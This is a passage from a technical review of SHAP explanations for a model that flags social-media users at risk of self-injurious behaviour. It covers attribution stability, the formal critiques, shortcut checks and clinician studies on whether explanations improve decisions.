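In the three-item example, post A's exact value of 0.265 is only a little higher than reply B's 0.215, so sampling error can swap their ranks. If each run averages 25 random orders, B will rank first in about 12% of runs. With 100 orders, this falls to about 1.5%. Pairing each order with its reverse works much better here, because every such pair ranks A first.

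If a display lists three items, a reasonable standard would be that the same three appear in at least nine of ten runs. The exact numbers don't have to match. If the third and fourth items keep swapping places, the display can list both. When the background posts are a random sample, each run should also draw a new sample, because otherwise all ten runs may have the same error.

With short histories, a developer can also compare the estimator's results with the exact values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) did this in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* for classifiers with only yes-or-no inputs, and the SHAP software's ranking almost never matched the exact one. That is worrying, but the test is strict, since swapping two unimportant inputs counts as a failure even though a moderator mostly needs the top of the ranking to be right.

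Passing this test shows only that the estimate is stable. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance* that a conclusion about importance can be stable and still be about the wrong kind of relevance.

### Two posts about the same worry

Suppose a user writes two nearly identical posts about being left out at school. The model gives a score of 0.1 with neither post and 0.6 with either one or both. SHAP averages each post's contribution over both orders in which the posts can be added. The first post added raises the score by 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an attribution of 0.25. Yet if the user deleted one of them, the score would stay at 0.6.

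The 0.25 is a fair share of the credit, but deleting one post has no effect. A moderator who wants to know whether the flag depends on a particular post needs the effect of deleting that post.

The problem gets worse with repetition. If the user writes six such posts, each gets 0.083. An unrelated post that always adds 0.10 would then rank above all six, although together they account for 0.50. A worry could drop off a moderator's shortlist because the user keeps writing about it. Treating similar posts as one unit avoids this, provided the developer can tell which posts are similar.

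In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) discuss a related example from the philosophy of explanation. Either of two mutations gives a beetle long wings, but only at certain temperatures. People prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because long wings require the right temperature, while either mutation will do. For a beetle with just one of the mutations, Shapley values would split the credit equally between that mutation and the temperature. Kumar and colleagues argue that people explain things by picking out the contrast that matters for their question, rather than by dividing credit in this way.

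### The joint effect that the bars hide

In the three-item example, 0.25 of the score appears only when A and B are both present. An additive model, which has no joint effects and just adds the three attributions to the base score, could produce exactly the same explanation. But for a user who had written only A, the original model gives 0.35 and the additive model gives 0.465. A moderator who sees only the three bars can't tell which kind of model produced them.

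One response is to report joint effects separately, using an interaction index. For a pair of items, the index measures how much their joint contribution exceeds the sum of their separate contributions, averaged over coalitions of the other items. For A and B, this is 0.25 without C and 0.22 with C, an average of 0.235. The method then subtracts half of each pair's value from the individual score of each item in the pair. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) mentions a family of such measures called n-Shapley values, which can also cover larger groups.

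| | Ordinary SHAP | With pairs shown separately |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.265 | 0.155 |
| B | 0.215 | 0.105 |
| C | −0.060 | −0.045 |
| A and B together | | 0.235 |
| A and C together | | −0.015 |
| B and C together | | −0.015 |
| Sum | 0.420 | 0.420 |

This also helps with the two similar posts. Each gets 0.50, and the pair gets −0.50, which makes the overlap obvious.

The drawback is that a history of 30 items has 435 pairs, and no moderator will read that many numbers. For long histories, it would be better to show only the largest joint effect, perhaps in a sentence such as "the score is high mainly because these two posts occur together".

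### What the formal critiques prove

Several papers argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining models at all. I would not dismiss the mathematics, but each result depends on assumptions about the model or the purpose of an explanation.

Kumar and colleagues' clearest example is a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and each averages zero, SHAP gives every input an equal share of the output, whatever the inputs' values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and SHAP gives each input 0.5, although one is 100 times the other. Kept and removed posts don't fit the assumptions of independence and zero averages well.

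Another of their examples matters more for measured features. A model has a single input *x*, with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output is 2 − (*x* − 1)². The average output is 0. For someone with *x* = 1, the output is 2, so the attribution is +2. This output is the maximum, so a higher *x* would lower it despite the positive attribution. If *x* measured late-night activity, a large positive attribution would not show whether more late-night activity would raise the score.

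Kumar and colleagues also show that redundant inputs can change the attributions of other inputs when replacements are conditional. Suppose input A adds 0.30 on its own but only 0.10 once input B is known. With two inputs, A gets the average, 0.20. Adding an exact copy of B to the data lowers this to 0.167, even though the model behaves the same way on all real data. Two auditors could therefore report different numbers just because one counted the copy as a separate input.

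#### Guessing from an attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers SHAP and every other method that meets two conditions. The attributions must have the correct sum, and when a model just adds up separate effects, each input must get the value it would get on its own.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any attribution, a small increase in one input would raise the score of some model with that attribution and lower the score of another. Therefore, no rule for using an attribution to predict whether the score will rise or fall can guarantee better results than random guessing.

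The theorem assumes that the input can take many values, that the background includes values well away from the user's own, and that the model could be any member of a rich class, such as neural networks. The theorem describes the worst case, so trained models might behave better. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge which direction of change in an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, did much better on some of the tabular data but not on images. None of the datasets contained text.

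The theorem doesn't directly cover attributions for posts, because a post has only two states, kept or removed. It applies much better to measured features such as reading level. Its practical lesson still applies to posts, since the two similar posts each have an attribution of 0.25 even though removing either one doesn't change the prediction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model to answer it. This can take many runs when the inputs are continuous. In one of their examples, reliably detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs. But finding out what the model predicts without a particular post takes one run.

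#### Inputs that guarantee the output

Huang and Marques-Silva define importance differently. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values, once fixed, guarantee the output. Assuming yes-or-no inputs with all combinations equally likely, they found classifiers for which irrelevant inputs get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen with any number of inputs.

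Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a very small example:

| | Second input is 0 | Second input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First input is 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a case where both inputs are 1, the first input alone guarantees an output of 1, but its Shapley value is 0 and the second input's is 0.25. Learning the first input raises the expected output from the average of 0.75 to 1 if nothing else is known, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if the second input is already known, so the two effects cancel out.

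The example doesn't seem to show a mathematical flaw in SHAP, which divides up the difference from the average output and was never meant to find inputs that guarantee a result. It also doesn't violate the rule that unused inputs get zero, because the model uses the second input whenever the first is 0. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes that rule as an argument for independent replacements. But this defense of SHAP doesn't help a moderator who takes an attribution of zero to mean that a post made no difference.

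Later work in this debate keeps Shapley values but changes the way it scores coalitions. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problems entirely to the scoring in earlier methods. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses an alternative based on whether fixing a coalition's inputs is enough to guarantee the prediction. If a coalition scores 1 when it is enough and 0 otherwise, the first input in the example gets a Shapley value of 1 and the second gets 0.

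The same idea could work for flags. With a threshold of 0.50, the three-item user stays flagged only if A and B are both present, with or without C. A and B would get 0.5 each and C would get 0. "The flag needs both of these posts" is much easier to understand than three decimals. But the method doesn't solve the problem of similar posts, because two similar posts would still get half the credit each even when deleting either one changes nothing. It also doesn't show how far the score is above the threshold.

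#### Transformers and repeated words

Leemann and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, cannot represent additive models, apart from trivial cases. A transformer's attention mechanism takes a weighted average of its inputs, so the average for "perfect perfect perfect" is the same as for "perfect", whereas an additive model would count the word three times. The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers receive, but the team's experiments with unmodified models gave similar results.

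In one experiment, several models were trained on texts generated from ten words, each with a fixed effect on the log-odds. The effect of "perfect" was 1.5. SHAP was then used to explain the models' scores for texts made up of "perfect" repeated different numbers of times. For a simple fully connected network, the attributions were close to 1.5 per word. For BERT and GPT-2, the attributions were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

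BERT's output barely changed as the word was repeated, so BERT had not learned the additive rule. SHAP divided up the output BERT gave, so the experiment doesn't show that SHAP misdescribed BERT. It is better evidence against using SHAP to discover patterns in the data, because the model may not have learned them.

SHAP's attributions add up correctly even when the model isn't additive, but they can be unreliable for predicting what happens when several words are removed. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten words and compared the predicted and actual changes. Their own method, SLALOM, had up to 70% less error than the next best method. It gives each word two numbers, one for its effect on its own and one for its weight relative to other words. For example, "the" can have a positive effect on its own but so little weight that almost any other word overrides it. Two numbers per post might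 also suit EARLY-SIB, which averages over items, but moderators would have twice as many numbers to interpret.

### When two methods disagree

Different attribution methods can rank the same user's posts differently. Suppose the user with two similar posts also has an unrelated one that always adds 0.10:

| Method | Each similar post | Unrelated post |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one post from the full history | 0 | 0.10 |
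| Add one post to an empty history | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Removal puts the unrelated post first, and the other two methods put it last. All three are correct answers to different questions.

Raskutti and colleagues list several things people mean when they call an input important. The input may change the model's output, be associated with the outcome, add information that the other inputs lack, improve the best achievable predictions, or cause the outcome. Late-night posting could be associated with later SIB, add no information when the inputs already include poor sleep, and have no effect on a particular model's score. Raskutti and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't benchmark methods against each other unless the methods address the same kind of importance.

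Disagreement between two methods therefore indicates an error only when both estimate the same quantity. If KernelSHAP and permutation sampling use the same background and still rank posts differently, at least one needs more runs. SHAP and one-at-a-time removal answer different questions, so if they disagree, the developer has to decide which question the moderator is asking. Averaging the two rankings would not answer either question.

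How well a method explains one model is a poor predictor of how well it explains another. Leemann and colleagues scored several methods on film reviews by changing words in order of their attributions, where lower scores are better. On BERT, LIME and SHAP were almost tied, at 0.024 and 0.026. On GPT-2, LIME scored 0.230 and SHAP 0.042. Agreement between methods is only modest evidence that their explanations match the model, because the methods may share the same unrealistic background.

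### Faithful explanations of a bad model

A shortcut is a pattern that helps a model on its training data but fails on other data or is a poor reason for a decision. A faithful explanation should reveal any shortcut the model uses. But a reviewer who sees a sensible-looking post at the top of the list may never suspect that the model responded to something else.

The labels behind EARLY-SIB could encourage a shortcut based on tags. In the training set for Blum and colleagues' detector, every post labelled SIB had a suicide-related tag, and the random comparison posts had none. Labelling every tagged post as SIB would therefore give a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.80 on this set, without using any of the text.

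Their detector learned more than this. Its F1 score was 0.88 on the "hard" posts, which mention suicide without disclosing SIB, compared with 0.96 overall. If those posts are all No-SIB, an F1 of 0.88 means it mislabelled about one in five. Some users in the SIB class may therefore have discussed suicide without disclosing anything about themselves, and EARLY-SIB may have learned partly to predict who joins such discussions.

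The model may also use thread topics as a shortcut. The title-and-tag branch does well on its own, so a teenager who often comforts others in threads about self-harm might get flagged repeatedly. The topic may be a real statistical signal on this forum, and high SHAP attributions for those replies would be accurate, but the topic would still be a bad reason to treat the teenager as someone at risk.

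Combining datasets can also create shortcuts. Ur Rehman and colleagues merged eRisk, which has labels for depression but none for suicidal ideation, with CLPsych, which has labels for suicide risk. A model could partly separate "depressed" from "suicidal" by learning which dataset a post came from, for example from its length or its community's habits. The researchers kept each user's posts entirely in either the training or the test data, but this doesn't prevent the shortcut, and a high attribution for "die" wouldn't rule it out. Testing the model on a third dataset that contains both classes would be more informative.

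The most direct test for a shortcut is to change the suspected cause and keep everything else the same. A developer could replace the thread titles of flagged users with neutral ones while keeping the users' own words. If most of the flags disappear, they depended on the titles. Attributions can suggest what to test, as the high attribution for age did for Bento and colleagues, but a low attribution is weak evidence that a model ignores an input. A developer can deliberately build a model whose attributions hide what it relies on.

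### Four checks, in order

The first check below takes the least computation because it needs only extra model runs. Planting a signal and retraining both require training new models.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top items, then compare with deleting random items | The score falls much more without the top items | The score falls by about the same amount |
| Plant a known signal | The item with the signal ranks first for nearly every user | The signal drives the score, but other items rank first |
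| Randomise the model's weights | The new rankings match the old ones no better than chance | The same items stay on top |
| Retrain with a new random seed | Models with similar accuracy rank the same items highly | The scores are similar, but the top items differ |

**Deleting items.** In the three-item example, deleting the top item, A, lowers the score by 0.37, while deleting a random item lowers it by 0.20 on average. A developer would average this comparison over many flagged users, leaving out users with only one item because their top item and a random item are the same.

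The random comparison is essential because deleting anything can change a score. In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, such a control showed that the phrases justifying a risk level carried no more information about a person's risk factors than arbitrary text of the same length.

The test has two weaknesses. It favours methods that work by deleting inputs, such as SHAP, so a pass is weaker evidence than it seems. It can also fail a correct explanation. When two posts say the same thing, deleting only the top one changes nothing, so the developer should also delete the top two together, then the top three.

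A deletion test checks the order of the items but not the size of their attributions. To test the size, a developer can compare the change the attributions predict with the actual change. The attributions of A and B understate the effect of deleting either one alone, but together they predict a fall of 0.48, close to the actual fall of 0.47.

To plant a signal, the developer copies the training data, adds a harmless invented tag such as "green kite" to one post each from most SIB users and very few others, and trains a new model on the copy. For test users with the tag, the explanation should rank the tagged post first.

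Before blaming the explanation for a failure, the developer has to remove the tag and see whether the score falls, to check that the model learned the signal. In Leemann and colleagues' experiment with "perfect", for example, BERT never learned the rule they had planted. Adding the tag to two posts by the same user would also show how the method handles repetition. Passing the test is only partly reassuring, because one obvious tag is much easier to find than a combination of weak signals in 20 replies.

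A developer can check an explanation by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers and explaining the same users again. The explanation should change completely, because the model has lost everything it learned. If the longest post still comes first for most users, the ranking probably reflects post length more than what the model learned. Raskutti and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some methods for explaining image classifiers can be insensitive to the model or the labels.

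SHAP should usually pass this test, because it depends entirely on the model's outputs. A failure may point to a software error, such as explaining saved scores from the old model. In a history of only three items, the same item will rank first for both models a third of the time by chance, so longer histories are a better test.

The developer retrains the model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. EARLY-SIB trains quickly enough to make this practical. In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, three training runs that differed only in their seed scored 0.60, 0.61 and 0.52 at identifying risk factors. Models that vary this much in accuracy could easily vary in what they rely on.

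If explanations change between training runs, each may still accurately describe its own model. But a post's importance then depends on the accidents of one run, so a moderator should not treat it as a discovery about the user. It is also useful to train a model on shuffled labels, because that model can't have learned a real link between posts and SIB. If the same posts still rank as important in its explanations, the explanations are not describing what the original model learned.

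### Agreement with human annotators

Researchers often ask people to mark the important words or posts and then measure how well an explanation matches those marks. This tests plausibility, because the annotators mark what seems worrying to them without knowing what the model computed.

Suppose a model flags a user because of the title of someone else's thread, while annotators highlight the user's own sentence "there's nobody to sit with at lunch". If explanations are scored by how well they match the annotations, a faithful explanation that points to the title scores low, while one that points to the sentence scores high even though it hides the model's shortcut. A program that searches for sad words without running the model might score higher than both.

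Leemann and colleagues measured agreement with people separately from other qualities. For BERT, SLALOM's weights predicted which words people had marked in restaurant reviews slightly better than its effect scores did (0.807 against 0.786, where 0.5 is chance). But on film reviews, the weights were a much worse guide to which words went with good or bad reviews. Their correlation with a simple word-counting model, used as a stand-in for the truth, was 0.35, compared with 0.62 for the effect scores.

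People also find ways to accept explanations that don't match their expectations. Kumar and colleagues describe fieldwork with a corporate data science team whose managers called a model useful because its most important inputs matched their business intuitions. When other inputs seemed odd, a data scientist told them that models can find things people don't know. Expected and unexpected inputs were both taken as support for the model, so no list of inputs could have counted against it.

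Plausibility still matters, because a moderator can't do much with an explanation that makes no sense to them. Comparing explanations with human judgement is most useful after the explanations have passed the other checks. If a faithful explanation then highlights posts that experienced moderators consider irrelevant, the developer has good reason to suspect the model.

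## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can describe a model perfectly and still leave a clinician's decision unchanged, or make it worse. Researchers who study explanations with clinicians have measured four different outcomes, and it is easy to mistake success on one for success on another:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | How it can improve without better decisions |
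|---|---|---|
| Understanding the display | Questions about what the display means | The clinician correctly reads the explanation of a wrong prediction |
| Liking it | Ratings, or a choice between displays | The most popular display is the quickest to skim |
| Following the advice | How far a decision moves towards the advice | The advice is wrong |
| Deciding correctly | Comparison with a known answer or with experts | It can't, unless the answer key is poor |

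None of the studies below tested SHAP on risk scores from social media. They come from areas such as sepsis, blood transfusion and ultrasound, where clinicians already know how to interpret most of the inputs.

### Do clinicians understand SHAP, and do they like it?

In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, eight displays each from a tool that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 cases. In all 240, they said the values helped them understand how the tool had produced its result, and all 30 preferred the version with SHAP.

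The medical students Rago and colleagues tested did much worse at choosing the correct meaning of a SHAP chart's percentages, perhaps because that is harder than seeing which measurement raised a score. The unanimous approval is less informative than it looks, because people tend to say yes when asked whether extra information helped them. The study's main outcomes were understanding and self-reported understanding, so it can't show whether anyone would have treated a patient differently.

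Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) compared SHAP with two alternatives in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* Ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, reviewed predictions about whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. For each patient, they saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the variables depend on each other). Specialists in infectious diseases preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors preferred it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree.

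Bergomi and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, but the clinicians still agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Correct predictions can account for at most 50 of every 86 agreements, so the clinicians accepted at least 36 of every 50 wrong predictions, or 72%.

That figure is worrying, but SHAP may not be the cause. The clinicians saw all three explanations before they answered, and nobody recorded what they would have decided without the prediction. The wrong predictions also came last, after five correct ones had given the clinicians reason to trust the model. The think-aloud sessions suggest that the wrongly predicted cases were also harder, and agreeing with a wrong prediction about a borderline patient is a smaller mistake than agreeing with an obviously wrong one.

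SHAP was also the favourite in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, for which Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German professionals in cardiovascular care. The participants saw three explanations of the same prediction about a patient with heart failure. They liked SHAP for its chart, and found Anchors, which gives a short rule behind a prediction, too superficial. They valued counterfactuals, which describe what would have to be different for the prediction to change, because these seemed to suggest an action. With a suicide-risk flag, reading a counterfactual that way could mislead a clinician. It can show that the flag depends on a certain post, but deleting the post would not help the patient.

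*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* reports that adding explanations did not significantly change professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that more trust is an improvement only if the advice is trustworthy.

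#### Explanations that contradict each other

Clinicians seem untroubled by explanations that disagree. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The researchers showed them alerts that had correctly predicted a patient's deterioration, each with explanations from two methods. In one case, the main factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. Most of the clinicians did not mind, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient either way, and one senior nurse said that a poor explanation would be no reason to ignore an alert.

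This attitude makes sense in intensive care, where a nurse can check the patient in person. It would transfer poorly to a forum, because a moderator often can't examine the user and may have only the explanation and the posts to go on. The interviews also used only correct alerts, and the clinicians warned that too many false positives would erode their trust and cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms. This is a concern for EARLY-SIB, because nine in ten of its flags are false alarms.

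The interviewees expected explanations to matter most while clinicians are still deciding whether to trust a tool, and less once they have seen how often it is right. If so, a SHAP chart might be most persuasive before reviewers have had time to learn the tool's error rate.

### Following the advice more often

A common measure of how much advice influences someone is the weight of advice. It compares a person's first judgement with their final one:

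$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final judgement} - \text{first judgement}}{\text{advice} - \text{first judgement}}$$

Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends four, and the surgeon settles on three. The weight of advice is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision (2025)* describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of ordering blood products before surgery. They made decisions before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice came as a result alone, as a result with SHAP, or as a result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each format had six fictional cases, and the researchers varied the order of the formats between participants. The average weight of advice was:

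| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and a clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The published averages imply 11 faculty members, 9 fellows and 43 residents, so the figures for the two senior groups are rough. Across all 63 clinicians, the weight of advice was about 0.5 for the result alone, 0.6 with SHAP and 0.7 with the interpretation as well. Differences between the formats were significant for faculty and residents but not for fellows.

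The effect also differed by department. In emergency medicine, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with SHAP and 0.83 with the interpretation. Among surgical staff, it went from 0.48 to 0.50 and 0.58, which is not a significant change. A hospital-wide average could therefore hide a department where the explanations have little effect.

SHAP with a clinical interpretation influenced clinicians more than SHAP alone, which fits the finding that people prefer sentences to charts. But the interpretation may also have supplied a medical argument for the recommendation, in which case clinicians may have been responding to that argument rather than to a better description of the model.

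#### Why more acceptance is not more accuracy

The experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, none of which shows whether the final decisions were right. In the example with the surgeon, moving from two units to four gives a weight of advice of 1 whether the patient needs four units or two.

With the result alone, faculty members moved much less than residents, with a weight of advice of 0.34 against 0.51. With SHAP, the gap nearly disappeared. This was an improvement if the faculty had been resisting good advice, but it weakened a safeguard if they had been relying on well-founded judgement. The weight of advice cannot distinguish between these two cases.

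If an explanation makes all flags on a forum equally more persuasive, a reviewer may act on many more false alarms and few more true cases. Suppose that 10 of 100 flags are correct, and that the reviewer acts on half of all flags without an explanation and on 60% with one. With the explanation, the reviewer acts on one more true case and nine more false alarms. To improve the ratio, an explanation would have to make correct flags more convincing than wrong ones.

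### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) directly tested the accuracy of clinicians' decisions in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and twelve with one, and a third of the recommendations were wrong.

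The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation at all
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- a heuristic, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia

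Jacobs and colleagues simulated the recommendations rather than generating them with a model, so that they could control which were wrong. The feature-based explanations pointed to facts about the patient, as a SHAP chart does, but they were not SHAP values.

Five experienced specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the most common rating of the drug they chose. Without advice, the average was 0.357. With advice, it was:

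| Explanation | Advice correct | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 0.357 to 0.298 without an explanation and to 0.262 with a feature-based explanation. The explanation accounts for at most 0.036 of the total fall of 0.095.

Only wrong advice with a feature-based explanation differed significantly from unaided decisions, but this doesn't mean that it differed significantly from wrong advice alone. The 95% confidence intervals for the two overlap a lot, at 0.214 to 0.310 with the explanation and 0.250 to 0.345 without. The experiment is therefore good evidence that explanations don't protect clinicians from bad advice, but only weak evidence that they make bad advice more harmful.

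Feature-based explanations also had almost no benefit to offset the possible harm, raising accuracy only from 0.394 to 0.397 when the advice was correct. The clinicians showed no sign of noticing the problem, as their average confidence was 3.67 out of 5 both without advice and with wrong advice that came with a feature-based explanation.

#### Clinicians who liked the advice and ignored it

The clinicians in this experiment sometimes relied too much on the system, but they also failed to use much of its good advice. They averaged 0.356 with the advice, almost exactly what they scored without it. Following the top recommendation every time, even when it was wrong, would have scored 0.667.

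Clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Clinicians with greater familiarity also tended to be less accurate and more confident, and to rate the recommendations as more useful. The clinicians who rated the tool most highly therefore tended to use it least, so a developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would have misjudged how much they used it.

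The study's design may explain some of the reluctance. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians couldn't learn how reliable the advice was, as they could if their clinic used one tool for months.

#### Is accuracy the right measure?

In a letter, *When is accuracy off-target?*, McCradden (2021) questions the scoring. The choice of antidepressant depends partly on the patient's preferences, such as which side effects they will tolerate, and on what they can afford. A doctor who prescribes a cheaper drug than the experts chose has not necessarily made a mistake. Diagnosis is different, because the patient's preferences don't determine whether a disease is present.

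The objection is fair, but it does not show that the explanations helped. The study compared each clinician's own decisions across conditions, and the patients' preferences stayed the same. So if wrong recommendations moved clinicians towards drugs that specialists considered poor choices, respect for patients' wishes is unlikely to be the reason.

McCradden also suggests that feature-based explanations might be especially persuasive because they resemble clinical reasoning. Clinicians combine medical evidence with facts about the patient, and a list of such facts can make it look as if the model has done the same. A SHAP chart based on someone's posts could easily have this effect. A psychiatrist who sees "can't sleep" and "nobody to sit with" next to a high score may assume that the model has weighed the case as a colleague would.

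The distinction between diagnosis and treatment also applies to a single suicide-risk flag. Researchers can check whether the flagged user later disclosed SIB, but deciding whether a moderator should have written to that user takes judgement, and the answer depends on the forum, the user's age and what the message would say.

### How often must the advice be right?

If explanations make good and bad advice equally persuasive, their overall value depends on how often the advice is right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured the effects of explaining both right and wrong advice in *AI Transparency Paradox*. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 diagnostic cases each and paid them more for accurate probability estimates. The students estimated how likely each possible diagnosis was, saw advice from the language model GPT-4, and then revised their estimates. Some saw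 only the advice, while others also saw an explanation in words rather than SHAP values.

When the advice was correct, explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, they lowered it by 4.6 points. The advice was correct 73.4% of the time, so the average effect should be

$$0.734 \times 4.3 - 0.266 \times 4.6 \approx 1.9 \text{ points.}$$

Khanna and colleagues instead report 3.2 points. This equals the first half of the sum alone, so they may have left out the losses. Either way, explanations helped on average.

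With these two effects, explanations leave overall accuracy unchanged when about 52% of the advice is correct. About 10% of EARLY-SIB's flags are correct. If the same effects applied to them, explanations would lower the accuracy of reviewers' judgements about flagged users by about 3.7 points.

That figure is only an illustration. The students were diagnosing patients with advice that was usually right, and a reviewer who knows how often flags are wrong would presumably be more sceptical. The wording of the flag also matters, because "This user has a 10% chance of belonging to the SIB class" is not wrong advice when the user turns out to be fine. Still, the calculation shows that a result from a tool with 73% accuracy doesn't automatically apply to one with 10% precision, even if the explanations are equally good.

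The effects were largest among students who were unsure of the diagnosis beforehand. Explanations raised their accuracy by 13.8 points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 14.4 points when it was wrong. Khanna and colleagues emphasise the harm to this group, but if the advice were correct 73.4% of the time, the group's accuracy would rise by about 6.3 points on average, much more than everyone else's. Volunteer moderators without clinical training might well be similarly unsure, and so have more to gain or lose depending on how good the tool is.

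The students also underestimated by 23% how much the explained advice would persuade them. People who don't notice how much an explanation has influenced them can't correct for it, and interviewing them won't reveal the problem.

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, and estimate that this would be 25% to 40% more valuable than always showing them. For EARLY-SIB, this rule would rarely allow an explanation, because even high scores correspond to a fairly low chance of the predicted outcome on the real forum.

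### Individual clinicians respond differently

An explanation can have an average effect near zero because it does nothing, or because it helps some people and harms others. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) found an average effect near zero that hid both help and harm. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of training images, so it was not SHAP.

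| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With the estimate and an explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The model's estimate made a large difference. Adding the explanation made a further difference of 1.4 days, which was not significant and could be partly due to practice, because the explanations always came last. As with the antidepressants, the clinicians would have done better on average by copying the model.

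Individual participants varied widely around the averages. With explanations, one participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, another's fell from 97% to 69%, and some people's errors grew. Age, experience and attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit, but participants' own views of whether the explanations had helped did. The medical students, by contrast, had poor insight into their own reactions. The study had only ten participants, so neither finding about who benefits is secure.

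Nicolson and colleagues also distinguished helpful from harmful reliance. Over-reliance meant relying on the model when its estimate was worse than the participant's own, and under-reliance meant not relying on it when its estimate was better. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71, which was not statistically significant. The rise in confidence, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5, was statistically significant but tiny.

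This way of scoring would suit flags better than agreement alone, because reviewers get credit for dismissing a false alarm. But they have to judge each user before seeing the flag, which is artificial on a forum where nobody would look at most users without a flag.

#### Other trials and reviews

A few experiments have found that explanations improve clinicians' decisions. In a study that Rosenbacke and colleagues review, 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without annotations explaining the advice they received. The annotations made the internal and emergency medicine doctors' diagnoses more accurate but did not significantly improve the radiologists'. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes another study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting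 wrong ones, which clinicians using a flagging system would also need to do.

Haas and colleagues cite a more ambiguous case. Radiologists who saw heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the model were more accurate than those who used the same kind of system without heatmaps, but they overruled the model's mistakes less often. If a model is usually right, an explanation can therefore improve overall accuracy while making people worse at catching errors.

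In another study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, and nearly all of the improvement in their accuracy came from seeing a model's prediction. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when an explanation was added, but the second gain was not significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* identifies this study as one of the few with a low risk of bias.

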